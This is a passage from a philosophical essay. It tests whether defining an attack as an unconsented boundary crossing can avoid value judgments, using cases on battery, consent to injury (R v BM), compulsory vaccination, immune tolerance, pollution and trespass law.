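The test that replaced it, whether contact is "generally acceptable", can mean two things. If it means that people in this place do in fact accept the contact, a survey can settle the matter. But on a railway line where men often grope women and other passengers look away, the survey may find that people accept groping, and the test would then wrongly excuse it. If it means that people ought to accept the contact, the groping is a battery whatever the survey finds, but the definition then depends on a value judgment.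 In Collins v Wilcock itself, according to LawProf's *Collins v. Wilcock*, a police officer took hold of a woman's arm to stop her walking away. The court held that this went beyond touching somebody to get her attention and was a battery.

Even a clear refusal may not settle whether crossing someone's boundary is an attack. Kevin Marland found his partner drunk on a dark road, took her by the shoulders and moved her towards his car, knowing that she didn't want to go. She fell when he let go, and magistrates convicted him of assault. On appeal his lawyer argued that implied consent could exist alongside an actual refusal, as when somebody stops a person from jumping off a tall building. The judge rejected this argument. She accepted that there may be cases like the tall building in which one person can override another's refusal, but she did not think that guiding a drunk woman to a car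 was one of them. Doctors have even less freedom to override a refusal. Foster quotes an English judgment under which a mentally competent patient may refuse treatment for any reason or none, even if she will die. A rule that overriding a refusal is always an attack would therefore fit the medical case and Marland's, but it would also count stopping the person from jumping as an attack. An exception for people who are not competent to refuse might cover that rescue, if we could say what competence requires.

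### Injuries nobody may agree to

Consent was missing or doubtful in the examples so far, but in the Court of Appeal case *R v BM* (2018), the prosecution accepted that all three customers had consented. BM was a registered tattooist and piercer in Wolverhampton who had added "body modification" to his services. In 2012 he split one customer's tongue and removed another's nipple, and in 2015 he cut off the ear of Ezechiel Lott, who had signed a form acknowledging the risk. He used no anaesthetic. The court held that the customers' consent gave him no defence to charges of wounding with intent to do really serious harm. *Tongue splitting, ear removal and branding* (Keenan 2019) reports that he pleaded guilty and received a 40-month sentence.

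The court was applying a rule from R v Brown, a House of Lords case about sado-masochistic sex. Under that rule, consent is no defence to an injury that is more than trifling unless there is a good reason for inflicting it. Judges have made exceptions for surgery, boxing, tattooing, ear-piercing and ritual circumcision, among other things. The five judges in Brown split three to two, although they were considering the same injuries and nobody disputed the consent. Not long afterwards, the Court of Appeal decided that a husband who had branded his wife's buttocks with her consent had committed no crime.

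Lord Burnett, who gave the judgment in R v BM, admitted that no single principle covers the exceptions. He found that most of them may bring some social benefit or involve activities that it would seem unreasonable to punish when people agree to them. He wrote that creating a new exception would take "a value judgement which is policy laden", and he left that judgement to Parliament.

He refused to treat the tattooist's work as an extension of tattooing or surgery because it consisted of medical procedures done for no medical reason, by somebody outside the system of training and regulation that protects patients. He thought some of the customers were probably mentally ill and many vulnerable. Mr Lott could lawfully have cut off his own ear, but his autonomy did not extend to involving somebody else in what would otherwise be a crime.

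The judgment quotes Lord Mustill's remark in Brown that much surgery goes far beyond any injury to which consent could be a defence. The patient's consent is essential, but it can't be what makes the surgeon's work lawful. Lord Mustill therefore placed proper medical treatment "in a category of its own". On this view, Dalrymple's patient and Mr Lott consented equally well, and the surgeon commits no offence because he is practising medicine. Australian law seems to be similar. According to Bar News' *The limits of personal autonomy* (2024), a New South Wales court held in 2023, also in the case of a body modifier, that nobody can consent to grievous bodily harm outside the established exceptions.

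In his article *R v BM*, named after the case, Walker objects that the court never defined social benefit and never applied either of its two features to the facts. A judge who valued autonomy could have found a social benefit in letting people shape their own bodies. Walker also thinks it irrelevant that the tattooist had no medical reasons, because his purpose was aesthetic, and notes that the court had no evidence of widespread mental illness among such customers. These objections are strong, but his own position has a weaker foundation. He appeals to moral error theory, which holds that no moral claim has an objective basis, and this counts against a duty to respect autonomy as much as against a duty to restrict it. He therefore rests his case for leniency on the liberal character of the British state.

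Foster thinks the decision rests on human dignity, and so on a view of how people ought to live. The court would then have to account for the fact that Mr Lott would have offended against dignity just as much by cutting off his own ear. The legal scholar Dennis Baker, whom BioEdge quotes, applies dignity to surgeons too, and holds that a surgeon who performs risky cosmetic surgery merely because a vulnerable patient has requested it also wrongs her. Walker would acquit the tattooist and Baker would condemn some of the surgeons, but both could be right about what happened in each operation. Pegg (2019), in *Not so clear cut*, finds that the case did little to clarify the law on less serious modifications.

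A defender of the crossing definition can decline to follow the court. The tattooist did what Mr Lott had asked him to do to him, and it is odd to call that an attack, however foolish or illegal it was. Several of Lord Burnett's reasons, such as the lack of regulation and the cost of serious injuries to society, are reasons for banning a trade even if none of its customers are victims. So R v BM is a weak counterexample to the definition, though it does show that anyone who uses the legal meaning of consent also accepts the policy judgments that come with it.

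### Crossings and violations in the clinic

Psychotherapists distinguish boundary crossings from boundary violations. The boundary here is the usual limit of the professional relationship, which a therapist can overstep without touching anyone. Roughly, a crossing is a departure from usual practice that does the patient no harm and may help, such as accepting a home-made cake or visiting a patient in hospital. A violation harms or exploits the patient. *The Gray Areas of Boundary Crossings and Violations* argues for a spectrum between them, and warns that "boundary violation" has come to mean unethical practice and that clinicians who fear the label may become rigid and defensive.

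Critch uses nearly the same pair of words, but he uses the agent's own decision rule to distinguish a crossing from a violation. In therapy, the patient's agreement doesn't settle which one occurred. A therapist who sleeps with a patient commits a violation even if she proposed it, because he has taken advantage of her dependence on him. Harm is partly a factual matter, since one can find out whether a patient got worse. But a therapist who takes a stock tip from a patient may make money without the patient losing anything, and whether he exploited her depends on what a therapist may fairly take from the relationship.

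### Which parts are facts

A definition of consent could use only facts, such as what a patient said, what she knew, whether she understood it and whether anybody had drugged her. But it would give answers that many people reject, and each correction brings in a standard that consent must meet.

| Part of consent | Factual version | Doubtful result | Standard that would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
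| Information | She would have agreed if she had known everything | The surgeon who hid his church attacked her | Which facts he owed her |
| Pressure | Nobody threatened her | A daughter who threatens to sulk spoils her consent | Which threats are wrongful |
| Patients who can't answer | He would have said yes | No answer for F | What is good for her, and who decides |
| Everyday contact | People here accept it | Groping on the railway line is no attack | What people should have to accept |
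| Serious injury | Any injury she agrees to | The tattooist did not attack Mr Lott (many would accept this) | Which reasons for injury are good enough |

Fixing thresholds in advance can avoid the last column. According to the medical evidence in R v BM, a British cosmetic surgeon meets the patient at least twice and must give her two weeks to change her mind. Anyone can count meetings and days, whatever they think about cosmetic surgery. But a boundary-protector that followed this rule would let the surgeon cut a patient who understood nothing at either meeting, and would stop him from cutting one who understood everything at the first and wanted her operation the next morning.

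## Vaccination and the risk of infecting others

A patient who refuses surgery usually endangers only herself. Vaccination is a harder case for the crossing definition because refusing it may harm someone else. Suppose a nurse injects a bus driver against his will during an epidemic. The needle crosses his boundary without his consent, so the injection is an attack under the definition. If the nurse leaves him alone and he later infects a passenger, the virus enters the passenger's body without her consent and without passing through her perception. That is also an attack under the definition, so the nurse can't use it to choose between injecting the driver and leaving him alone.

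The definition may be right to classify a forced injection as an attack. Many people who support compulsory vaccination would agree that holding a man down and injecting him is an attack, but one that an epidemic can justify. But a boundary rule is meant to specify what a machine should prevent, and pandemics are among the dangers it is meant to help with. During an epidemic, a machine instructed to keep unconsented crossings near zero might fail whatever it did. It could instead minimize the number of crossings, vaccinating a refuser whenever one injection would prevent more than one infection. Applying that rule requires no value judgment, but it counts a needle prick as equal to a case of smallpox.

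### Carriers and people who might become carriers

If a man who knows he has measles coughs in his rival's face and the rival falls ill, the man has attacked him. *Libertarianism and Collective Action* (2018) describes a similar case, in which an infected man chooses to visit a ward of patients with weak immune systems, and likens it to poisoning. The crossing definition correctly counts both acts as attacks.

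The definition does worse with a teacher who feels fine and infects a pupil. The virus spreads the same way whether or not she knows she has it, so the definition wrongly counts her as an attacker. A clause requiring that the carrier knew she was infectious would fix this, and whether she knew is a question of fact. But to include a teacher who woke with a slight fever and went to work anyway, the clause would have to cover carriers who *ought* to have known. Two colleagues could agree on exactly how she felt that morning, how long a test would have taken and what other teachers do, and still disagree about whether she should have stayed at home.

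An unvaccinated person who isn't infected has nothing to pass on, so he has crossed nobody's boundary. Vaccination laws are mainly aimed at people like him, since a vaccine usually has to be given before infection. Under the definition, vaccinating him by force is an attack, but his refusal is not. Anyone who calls the refusal an attack has to count the risk that he will infect somebody later.

### Refusal as aggression

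Some libertarians have made this argument. It is hard for them to make because they generally hold that the state may coerce a person only to stop him from wrongfully harming others, not for the common good. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan compares compulsory vaccination to stopping an assault, which even people who distrust the state think is permissible. The comparison works for the man with measles, but applying it to someone who is merely susceptible assumes that risking an infection is already a kind of assault.

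Jason Brennan tries to justify that step in *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination* (2016). He imagines ten sharpshooters who are about to kill an innocent child, and you can't stop them. Their bullets will all hit at once, and any one of them would be fatal. The sharpshooters offer you the eleventh shot. Brennan thinks it would be wrong to take it, even though the child will die anyway, and that others could rightly force you not to. He explains this by the clean hands principle, which forbids people to take part in collectively imposing unjust harm or risk. He argues that people who refuse vaccines collectively expose others to disease, so the state may force them to get vaccinated.

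*Libertarianism and Collective Action* replies that the eleventh shooter is a poor model for a refuser. His bullet would be enough to kill the child by itself, so a libertarian can condemn him without any principle about groups. A refuser's choice is not enough to infect anybody. The paper illustrates this with a chain of infection in a population where three quarters of people are vaccinated. A, who refused the vaccine, catches a disease and meets four people, of whom only E is unvaccinated. E catches it and meets four more, including J, who couldn't have the vaccine, and J falls ill. E's refusal would not have harmed J if A had been vaccinated. (A's would not have either, if E had been.)

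The paper then offers a closer comparison, in which many programmers, acting separately and meaning no harm, each send a harmless parcel of code to the same website. Beyond a certain number, the parcels threaten to crash it. If it would be wrong to send the parcel that takes the total past that number, then people can have a duty not to join in a harm that none of them could cause alone. A strict libertarian might instead say that every parcel violates the owner's rights because it was sent without permission. The paper argues that this would also forbid lighting a bonfire whose harmless smoke drifts into the next garden.

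On this account, the state may compel vaccination only when population immunity is close to falling so low that refusers together endanger others, and must stop once immunity is high enough again. In the example, each infected person infects one other, so the disease neither spreads faster nor dies out. If more people were vaccinated, outbreaks would die out. The paper concludes that one more refuser in a well-protected population adds risk only to himself. This seems too strong, because an outbreak that soon dies out can still begin with a refuser who catches measles abroad and gives it to a baby too young for the vaccine.

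The rule also treats refusers differently for reasons unrelated to what they did. Suppose a town has a hundred refusers and needs forty more vaccinations to be safe. After the fortieth injection, nobody may coerce the remaining sixty, though they have behaved exactly like the others. An act's danger can reasonably depend on the surroundings, since firing a rifle into a crowded field is more dangerous than firing it into an empty one. But here the town would have to decide whom to inject first, and the number of bits or infections wouldn't settle that.

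### One bullet in six

In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle*, Matt Zwolinski raises the general problem of risk with an example from the economist David Friedman. Someone puts one bullet in a six-shot revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at your head and pulls the trigger. This is plainly an attack, since it has a one in six chance of shooting you. But if the chamber is empty, nothing crosses your boundary, so the crossing definition doesn't count it as an attack.

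Critch's infiltration does depend on the probability of being shot, but in the wrong way. It measures how much an observer can learn from the cylinder's position about whether you will be shot. Before seeing it, the observer is exactly as uncertain with one bullet as with five, so both score about 0.65 bits. A full cylinder scores 0, for the same reason that the sure poison did.

Zwolinski criticises the principle that aggression is always wrong. He argues that it allows only two rules about risk. Either no risk is aggression until it harms someone, which permits the revolver, or every risk is aggression, which forbids driving cars and flying aeroplanes over towns. The second rule would also forbid choir practice in flu season. The obvious repair to the crossing definition is to set a threshold between these extremes and count an act as an attack if the chance of an unconsented crossing exceeds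 it.

Suppose a million people each do something that has one chance in a million of killing a stranger, and each endangers a different stranger. The expected number of deaths is

1,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1

and, if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one person dies is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

With a threshold of one in a thousand, none of the million people has attacked anyone, though somebody will probably die. If all the risks fall on one stranger instead, he has a 63 per cent chance of being killed. We could apply the threshold to the total risk each victim faces, but then we'd have to say which of the million should stop, as with the hundred refusers.

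A fixed risk threshold would be a factual standard, but no threshold gives acceptable answers across different activities. Brennan mentions a bomb with one chance in 10,000 of exploding. Planting it near somebody's house is surely an attack. Yet a lifetime of careful driving may well expose other people to a greater total risk, and we don't call careful drivers attackers.

Brennan separates the two with a test from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Exposing a person to a risk can be acceptable if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers benefit from a system that lets everyone drive, whereas the bomb's neighbours gain nothing from it. The test gives the right answers here, but people who agreed on all the facts about accidents and journeys could still disagree about whether the system was equitable. For example, a man who can't drive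 and lives beside a motorway might well think it isn't.

Bernstein (2017) argues in *The case against libertarian arguments for compulsory vaccination* that two libertarian defences of the policy either fail to justify it or justify too much. In a post for a BMJ blog, he objects that Brennan's definition of unacceptable risk depends on whether imposing the risk increases welfare, and libertarians don't allow the state to restrict liberty for the sake of welfare. The crossing definition has much the same problem if it uses Hansson's test, which depends on what works to people's advantage.

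### What the judges weighed

The best-known American case on compulsory vaccination is the US Supreme Court's *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905). In February 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the board of health ordered everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to be vaccinated. Jacobson refused. He said a childhood vaccination had made him suffer badly for a long time, and that he had seen a similar result in his son. A court fined him five dollars. He argued that vaccinating anyone who objected was "nothing short of an assault upon his person". Under the crossing definition, it is also an attack.

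The Supreme Court upheld the fine, with two judges dissenting. Justice Harlan appealed to self-defence and "paramount necessity", and compared the law to quarantine and conscription. But people normally defend themselves against an attacker, and as far as anyone knew Jacobson was healthy. Harlan treated the epidemic as the threat and never claimed that Jacobson had attacked anybody. His opinion therefore gives more support to the view that a compulsory injection can be a justified attack than to the view that refusing one is aggression.

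Harlan asked whether the regulation was "reasonable", without giving a figure for how much danger would justify it. He left room for courts to intervene if officials used the power in an "arbitrary" or "oppressive" way. He added that it would be cruel to vaccinate an adult whose health made him unfit for it, and read the law as not requiring this. Applying these terms requires weighing the risks as well as estimating them. Two doctors could agree on the exact chance that a vaccine would harm a frail man, and on how many infections it would prevent, and still disagree about whether making him have it would be oppressive.

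The European Court of Human Rights had better figures when it decided *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* more than a century later, in 2021. A father complained about a fine for not having his two teenage children vaccinated, and five families complained that preschools had turned away their unvaccinated children. By sixteen votes to one, the court found no violation of the right to respect for private life. Toebes, in *Introductory Note to Vavřička v. Czech (Eur. Ct. H.R.)*, calls the ruling a significant step, given how much vaccination rules differ across Europe.

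The Czech government told the court that five or six of the roughly 100,000 children vaccinated each year suffered serious and possibly lifelong damage, or about one in 17,000 to 20,000. The court called this risk "remote" and held that a state could require families to accept it for the sake of the few children who can't be vaccinated. The risk is a little over half the chance that Brennan's bomb will explode, and no court would let somebody plant a bomb because the risk was remote. The purpose of the vaccination duty, which the judges described as "social solidarity", made the difference. They also asked whether the duty met a "pressing social need" and was proportionate to its aims, and allowed the Czech authorities wide discretion in answering.

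Judge Wojtyczek, who dissented, accepted that a duty to vaccinate could be justified, but he wanted separate evidence for each of the nine diseases on how it spreads, how well the vaccine works, how often the vaccine causes injury and how many people need it. He didn't think even complete figures would be enough to decide the matter, because experts "may calculate risk, but they cannot price it in axiological terms", that is, in terms of values.

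Neither law allowed officials to inject anyone by force. If the boundary is the skin, a fine or exclusion from preschool does not cross it, so the definition counts neither as an attack. If the boundary also includes property, a fine does cross it. The European Court found that the Czech authorities had interfered with the applicants' private lives, although nobody had vaccinated any of them against their will. It then had to decide whether the interference was justified.

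### When parents decide

Small children can't give informed consent to a vaccine, and many of them fight it. Wojtyczek pointed out that the Czech system punished parents and left them to persuade their children or hold them still. Yet when a mother agrees to a vaccination and her toddler screams, hardly anybody thinks the doctor has attacked him. The crossing definition therefore needs a clause that lets a parent's consent count as the child's.

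The same clause makes the injection an attack if she says no. To avoid that result, we would have to say when the state may overrule her. The majority in Vavřička held that states must centre decisions about children's health on their best interests, and that every child should have protection against serious diseases. Wojtyczek replied that parents, not the state, decide what is best for a child, except where the law has already limited their rights. Parents may also notice a risk specific to their own child that officials miss. No study of vaccine safety could settle whether the parents or the state should prevail when both have acted in good faith.

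The argument that refusing vaccination puts others at risk doesn't apply to tetanus, because people don't catch it from one another. The order to the father in Vavřička covered tetanus as well as polio and hepatitis B, and the court accepted compulsion for tetanus too, to protect the child.

No one had the power to consent for F, the woman whose sterilization the House of Lords allowed. With a child, several people may claim that power, including two parents who disagree. An observer could accept whomever the law names, but then a state could make any injection consensual by naming itself. Asking what the child will say when she grows up doesn't help much either, because her answer depends partly on who is allowed to decide for her now. A girl raised by parents who distrust vaccines may come to distrust them too.

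### What immune systems let in

The body has to distinguish dangerous intruders from harmless ones without relying on anyone's opinion, and immunologists once thought it did so by origin. In the theory associated with Frank Macfarlane Burnet, the immune system responds to whatever is foreign and leaves the body's own substances alone. This resembles a definition of attack that counts anything crossing the boundary as an attack simply because it enters.

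Bodies tolerate many things that they should fight according to this theory. *How tissue injury alarms the immune system* points out that brushing one's teeth often lets bacteria into the blood without causing sepsis, and that a pregnant woman does not reject her fetus, although half of its antigens (the molecules that immune cells can recognize) come from the father.

Charles Janeway pointed out another difficulty in 1989. To get an immune response to a foreign protein in the laboratory, researchers usually had to mix it with an adjuvant, an added substance that often contained bits of microbe. As *The Activation and Inactivation of Mature CD4 T cells* recounts, he called this the "immunologists' dirty little secret". He proposed that the immune system distinguishes infectious from noninfectious material by recognizing molecular patterns that microbes have and the body lacks. Many vaccines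 therefore need adjuvants, since a purified piece of a virus may be entirely foreign and still provoke too little response to protect anyone.

In 1994 Polly Matzinger went further and proposed that the immune system responds to danger, detected through signals from damaged cells. According to *The danger theory*, her account allows the immune system to respond to the body's own parts when they are dangerous and to tolerate foreign things that are not, such as gut bacteria. Gout may be an example of an immune response without anything foreign present, because the uric acid crystals that cause it form inside the body. Immunologists still argue about both proposals. *An integrated view of immunological tolerance* objects that Janeway and his colleague Ruslan Medzhitov never directly addressed how mature T cells come to tolerate the body's own substances outside the thymus, the organ where these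 cells develop.

On either account, entry alone doesn't reliably predict what a body will fight. This counts against using entry as the sole sign of an attack, though it doesn't show that damage should replace it. Injecting someone with harmless saline without their consent is an attack, even though it may cause almost no immune response. Signs of damage can also mislead. An adjuvant triggers an immune response when there is no infection to fight, which is useful in a vaccine but would be a fault in a machine meant to detect attacks.

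## Pollution and crossings too small to forbid

A car's exhaust crosses the boundaries of everyone along the road, and the driver can't ask them all first, as a nurse can ask a patient before using a needle. In *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, the philosopher David Sobel (2012) imagines that driving cars, flying planes and making toasters all give off a pollutant whose only effect is to make people itch once a year. The itch is worse for people who have had more of the pollutant land on their skin, but even the worst itch is merely annoying.

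The pollutant acts on people's bodies without going through their perception, and none of them agreed to it, so under the crossing definition every driver attacks everyone downwind. A forced vaccination may well be a justified attack, but hardly anybody would call an ordinary drive to work an attack of any kind, so the definition wrongly counts it as one. Sobel has the pollutant fall on the skin because polluting the air people breathe might count as spoiling a shared resource instead of crossing a boundary.

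A rule based on the definition would also be ruinous, because it would forbid many ordinary activities. Sobel points out that if the rule forbids every crossing equally strictly, however small the harm, it takes as much public benefit to outweigh one itch as to outweigh the theft of a spare kidney. Traffic causes a great many itches, so the rule would forbid it, along with much of industry and perhaps most uses of fire. Nozick foresaw this result and rejected it.

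Evan Miyazono raised the same problem in a comment under *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*. He asked which toxins, and how much of them, a person can give somebody before it becomes a boundary violation. His examples were the carbon dioxide in his breath, a little ethanol, and a lot of ethanol. He couldn't think of a single rule that covered them all, though he said the fault might be his. Dalrymple's prediction-error test could allow the breath, because people typically live among others who breathe. But it would also allow smog in a city that has always had it, just as it allowed the lead in the water pipes.

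### Paying for the crossing

Nozick proposed letting people cross a boundary without consent if they pay full compensation, which must leave the other person, in his own judgment, no worse off than if nobody had crossed or paid. Drivers, for instance, might pay into a fund that sends everyone a few pence a year for the itch. Adding this condition to the definition would make a crossing an attack only if it is both unconsented and uncompensated. The stranger who pulled a man back from the bus would then not count as an attacker either, since the man is glad of it and needs no compensation.

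The compensation clause adds no value judgment to the definition, because whether someone is left no worse off in his own view depends on his preferences. But it excuses too much, since it would let someone creep up behind you and break your arm as long as he had the money ready to compensate you.

Nozick wanted to rule out such cases. He appealed to the fear that people would live in, to the unfairness of paying a victim the lowest sum he would have accepted, and to the wrong of using people as means. Sobel thinks none of this justifies a limit. A larger payment would cure the unfairness, and if being used makes the victim worse off, the crosser can compensate him for that too. A libertarian also can't treat fear by itself as a violation, because people may fear being left to die at the bottom of a well, and libertarians hold that nobody has to rescue them. If Sobel is right, the clause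 fails to cover the broken arm. He adds in a footnote that violence against a desperately poor person would require less compensation than the same violence against a rich one.

The clause doesn't reliably excuse pollution either. Sobel describes a man like the late Howard Hughes, who is very rich, cares little for the products of industry and dreads contamination. No payment will satisfy him, so anyone whose exhaust reaches him still counts as an attacker. We could measure his welfare objectively and decide that a pound compensates him for an itch, whatever he says. But two people who knew everything about him could still disagree about whether his dread should count.

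Other victims are impossible to pay. Before modern transport, smoke from a fire could drift to people whom the fire's owner had no means of reaching. Death is a further difficulty. Suppose a pollutant gives each of a billion people one chance in a billion of dying. Each of them might accept a penny for the risk, but on average one person will die, and if compensation is due for the actual harm, no sum will be enough. (Nozick suggested that people might sell the right to their posthumous compensation while they were alive.)

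### Rothbard's two positions

The economist Murray Rothbard, whose principle of non-aggression is Zwolinski's main target, at first accepted a ban. In *For a New Liberty*, he called air pollution that injures others "aggression pure and simple" and likened it to arson. He wanted courts to forbid anyone to put pollutants into the air. He gave the objection that this would raise industry's costs no more weight than the objection that abolishing slavery would raise the cost of growing cotton. If courts had let trucks drive across lawns to ease traffic, he argued, we would now have a transport system that ruined lawns. He thought a ban on pollution would push engineers towards cleaner machines.

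That argument is reasonable for smelters and car engines, but breathing can't be made cleaner. Rothbard might say that a little carbon dioxide is too minimal to be aggression. A post on the economics site Econlib replies that a factory owner could then say the same about his smoke. The breather and the factory owner would both be arguing that their emissions were reasonable, and the principle of non-aggression gives no clear way to decide between them.

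By the time of *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), Rothbard had narrowed his position. Radio waves pass through everyone's house without permission, and he didn't want to ban radio, so he proposed to "refine our concept of invasion" to cover only crossings that interfere with an owner's use or enjoyment of his property. Visible smoke and noxious smells would still count as aggression without proof of harm. Anything the senses can't detect would count only if the victim proved, beyond a reasonable doubt, that this particular emitter had harmed him.

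Rothbard treats a stench as aggression from the start, but an odourless gas as aggression only once somebody has proved damage. This almost reverses Critch's scheme, in which an unnoticed poison is a crossing and a stench isn't.

The 1982 rule excuses the drivers in Sobel's example. People feel the itch, but with millions of sources, nobody could show whose car had caused his. Rothbard accepted this consequence. Where polluters act separately, each would answer only for his own share of the damage, and Rothbard expected that victims of air pollution would usually "be able to accomplish very little" in court. But a standard of proof for punishing somebody doesn't settle whether he attacked anyone. A poisoner has attacked his victim even if nobody can trace him.

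### How much harm is enough?

A simpler repair is to count a crossing as an attack only if it does more than a small amount of harm. The philosophers Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka offer an exception of this kind. In their example, which Sobel quotes, somebody putting out a dangerous fire accidentally sends a chip of stone a hundred yards, and it lightly flicks a stranger's hand.

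The threshold gives the right answer for the stone chip but the wrong one for spitting in someone's face. Rothbard lists spitting among the acts that courts have properly held to be batteries, and cites a judge's remark from 1704 that "the least touching of another in anger is a battery". Spit may do less to the body than a year's exhaust, yet spitting on someone is an attack and driving past him isn't, so no single threshold of bodily harm can classify both correctly. If humiliation also counts as harm, someone has to decide how to weigh it against bodily harm.

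Perhaps the difference is that the person spitting aims at his victim. Whether he aimed is a question of fact, so a clause about aim would avoid value judgments. Otsuka similarly limits one of the rights of self-ownership to a right against being intentionally used as a means. Sobel replies with the case of a man who blows up his own house to build a new one, knowing that the blast will destroy part of somebody's body. The man neither aims at the victim nor uses him as a means, so a clause about aim would not count the blast as an attack. If we widened the clause to cover anything a person knew would happen, it would also count every driver who had heard about the itch as an attacker.

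Sobel would rather let the seriousness of a crossing rise continuously with its harm and risk. As an illustration, he suggests that a crossing that does N units of harm might be permissible if it brings others at least 20N units of benefit. If an itch is 1 unit of harm and losing a kidney is 100,000, causing the itch would require 20 units of benefit and taking the kidney two million. On this view, you may borrow a stranger's tennis racket without asking if it would save a life, but you may not take his kidney for the same purpose.

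These are sensible answers to when a crossing is permissible, but whether it is an attack is a different question. They also depend on someone measuring itches, kidneys and journeys to work on one scale, and two people who agreed on every medical and economic fact could still choose different numbers.

### Small doses that add up

In February 2024, Lakin used his contrast between harmless saline and deadly poison to propose a ranking that needs no such scale. He thinks preventing acts that destroy an agent's ability to maintain its boundary matters more for keeping agents safe than preventing acts that merely violate the boundary. He also compared stealing an object from a house with burning the house down, and entering a closed country illegally with overthrowing its government. This ranking would rightly place the yearly itch low. Whether an agent can still maintain its boundary is largely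 a factual question.

The ranking is coarse, though. A man who loses an eye can still maintain his boundary, so blinding him in one eye falls into the same class as making him itch. We would need a measure of harm again to rank the blinding above the itch.

One reader replied that repeated violations can add up to destruction. Somebody might inject a person with saline several times a day, or steal from a house so often that its owner could never accumulate anything. Enough illegal entries could leave a state unable to enforce its border laws.

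Pollution adds up in the same way, even when each polluter acts only once. Suppose 100 milligrams of a poison is fatal, the body never gets rid of it, and an emission counts as an attack only if it puts more than 0.001 milligrams into somebody. If 200,000 chimneys each put half that amount into the same man, he receives

200,000 × 0.0005 mg = 100 mg

and dies, although nobody has attacked him. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the lethal dose is L and the threshold is t, any number of emitters greater than L/t can kill him while each stays below t. Making the threshold ten times stricter only means that it takes ten times as many chimneys.

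With 400,000 chimneys, he would receive twice the lethal dose and would die even if one of them had shut down. No single owner then determines whether he dies, so Lakin's ranking, applied to one owner at a time, classes them all as mere violators.

Limiting the total dose that reaches each person has the same problem as limiting the total risk, because somebody has to divide up the permitted amount. Equal shares would give a hospital's boiler the same allowance as a firework factory's. Shares based on past emissions would reward whoever had polluted most. Anyone can apply either rule once it exists, but people choose between them by deciding what is fair.

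Another option is to cover pollution with a separate rule. In their exchange, Lakin and Dalrymple agreed that clean air would probably need one. Someone would still have to decide how clean the air must be. The copper smelter near Tacoma in *Bradley v. American Smelting and Refining Co* (Washington Supreme Court, 1985), for example, met the federal air-quality standards, but it complied with the local limit on particles only because the local agency had granted it a variance.

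### Trespass by particles

Trespass law has faced the same difficulty over land. Traditionally, a trespass is complete as soon as somebody or something enters, and the owner can win at least nominal damages without proving any harm. This rule is close to the crossing definition, with the property line as the boundary. The rule caused little trouble while courts required a direct entry by something people could see or touch.

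In the 1950s, an aluminium plant near Troutdale, Oregon, emitted about 800 pounds of fluorides a day on average. Some of this settled on the Martins' land and poisoned their cattle. The particles were too small to see, and the company argued that the Martins could at most sue for nuisance, meaning interference with their use and enjoyment of the land. That would have limited them to two years of damage, whereas a trespass claim covered the whole period. In July 1959, the Oregon Supreme Court, in *Martin et ux v. Reynolds Metals Co*, decided for the Martins and upheld their award of $91,500. Other courts had treated falling shotgun pellets as a trespass, and the judges saw no reason to exempt smaller objects. They preferred to consider an object's energy or force rather than its size, and cited E = mc².

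Taken literally, this would make anyone whose candle shines into a neighbour's garden a trespasser. The court answered that trifles, such as a grain of sand or diffuse light, don't count as trespass. It then had to explain an earlier case in which an outdoor cinema had lost to a neighbour whose floodlights spoiled its picture. The light was hardly a trifle, so the court suggested that this use of land did not merit protection against that kind of lighting. The cinema might have won if the neighbour had pointed the lights at the screen on purpose. The court acknowledged that trespass involves "a weighing process". Two judges could agree on how bright the lights were and how many customers stayed away, and still disagree about whether the cinema deserved protection.

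The question arose again over the Tacoma smelter. Michael and Marie Bradley, who had bought land four miles north of it in 1978, sued over particles of arsenic and cadmium that human senses could not detect. The Washington Supreme Court agreed that the entry of such particles could be a trespass. It also held that the company had intended the entry, because it had known since 1905 that the wind sometimes blew particles that way. This is the wide version of the clause about aim, and under it Sobel's drivers would be intentional trespassers too.

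The court then declined to apply the usual rule that an owner need not prove harm. It saw no useful purpose in letting every landowner within a hundred miles of a factory sue, and it feared that "the litigious few" would raise costs for everybody else. It therefore required the Bradleys to show "actual and substantial damages". The judges added this condition because of what the lawsuits would cost society. They had just held that the particles were an intrusion, so they were not deciding that harmless arsenic stays outside the boundary.

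The Bradleys could not meet that standard. A sample from their garden contained 53 parts per million of arsenic and 1.7 of cadmium, both above normal background levels. But two experts considered these levels harmless, and the couple offered no evidence of danger. In *Bradley v. American Smelting & Refining Co* (1986), a federal judge dismissed the whole case, holding that the couple's worry about their health was not enough for a nuisance claim either.

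The Oregon Supreme Court (1992) took a stricter view. A defendant argued that the smoke from his fire was too slight to count as a trespass, but the court held him liable because the smoke had entered his neighbours' property. The two courts could agree about where the smoke went and how little harm it did, and still disagree about whether the owner has a claim.

### Which way the harm runs

The Washington judges weighed the Bradleys' interests against those of people who benefit from manufacturing. The economist Ronald Coase had argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that every such dispute requires this kind of comparison. When a factory's smoke harms its neighbours, restraining the factory harms the factory. He therefore thought people should ask which party should be allowed to harm the other, rather than how to restrain the factory, with the aim of avoiding the more serious harm.

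One of his examples is a rancher whose third steer tramples $3 worth of a neighbouring farmer's crops each year. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he will keep the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him. If he isn't liable, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he gives up that money by keeping the steer. The steer costs him $3 either way, so if bargaining is free, he makes the same choice and the law determines only who pays.

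Coase argues that harm runs both ways, but he doesn't deny that the steer walks into the crops. A crossing still has a physical direction, so the strict crossing definition survives his argument. Arsenic travelled from the smelter to the Bradleys' garden, and the Bradleys sent nothing back. But the strict definition also counts every driver as an attacker. Most of the repairs excuse small crossings because they do little harm, and once harm matters, the polluter can point to the harm he would suffer by stopping. A defender could refuse to count that harm because the polluter is the one crossing. He would then have to explain why crossing decides whose harm counts, since he has conceded that a crossing alone doesn't make anyone an attacker.

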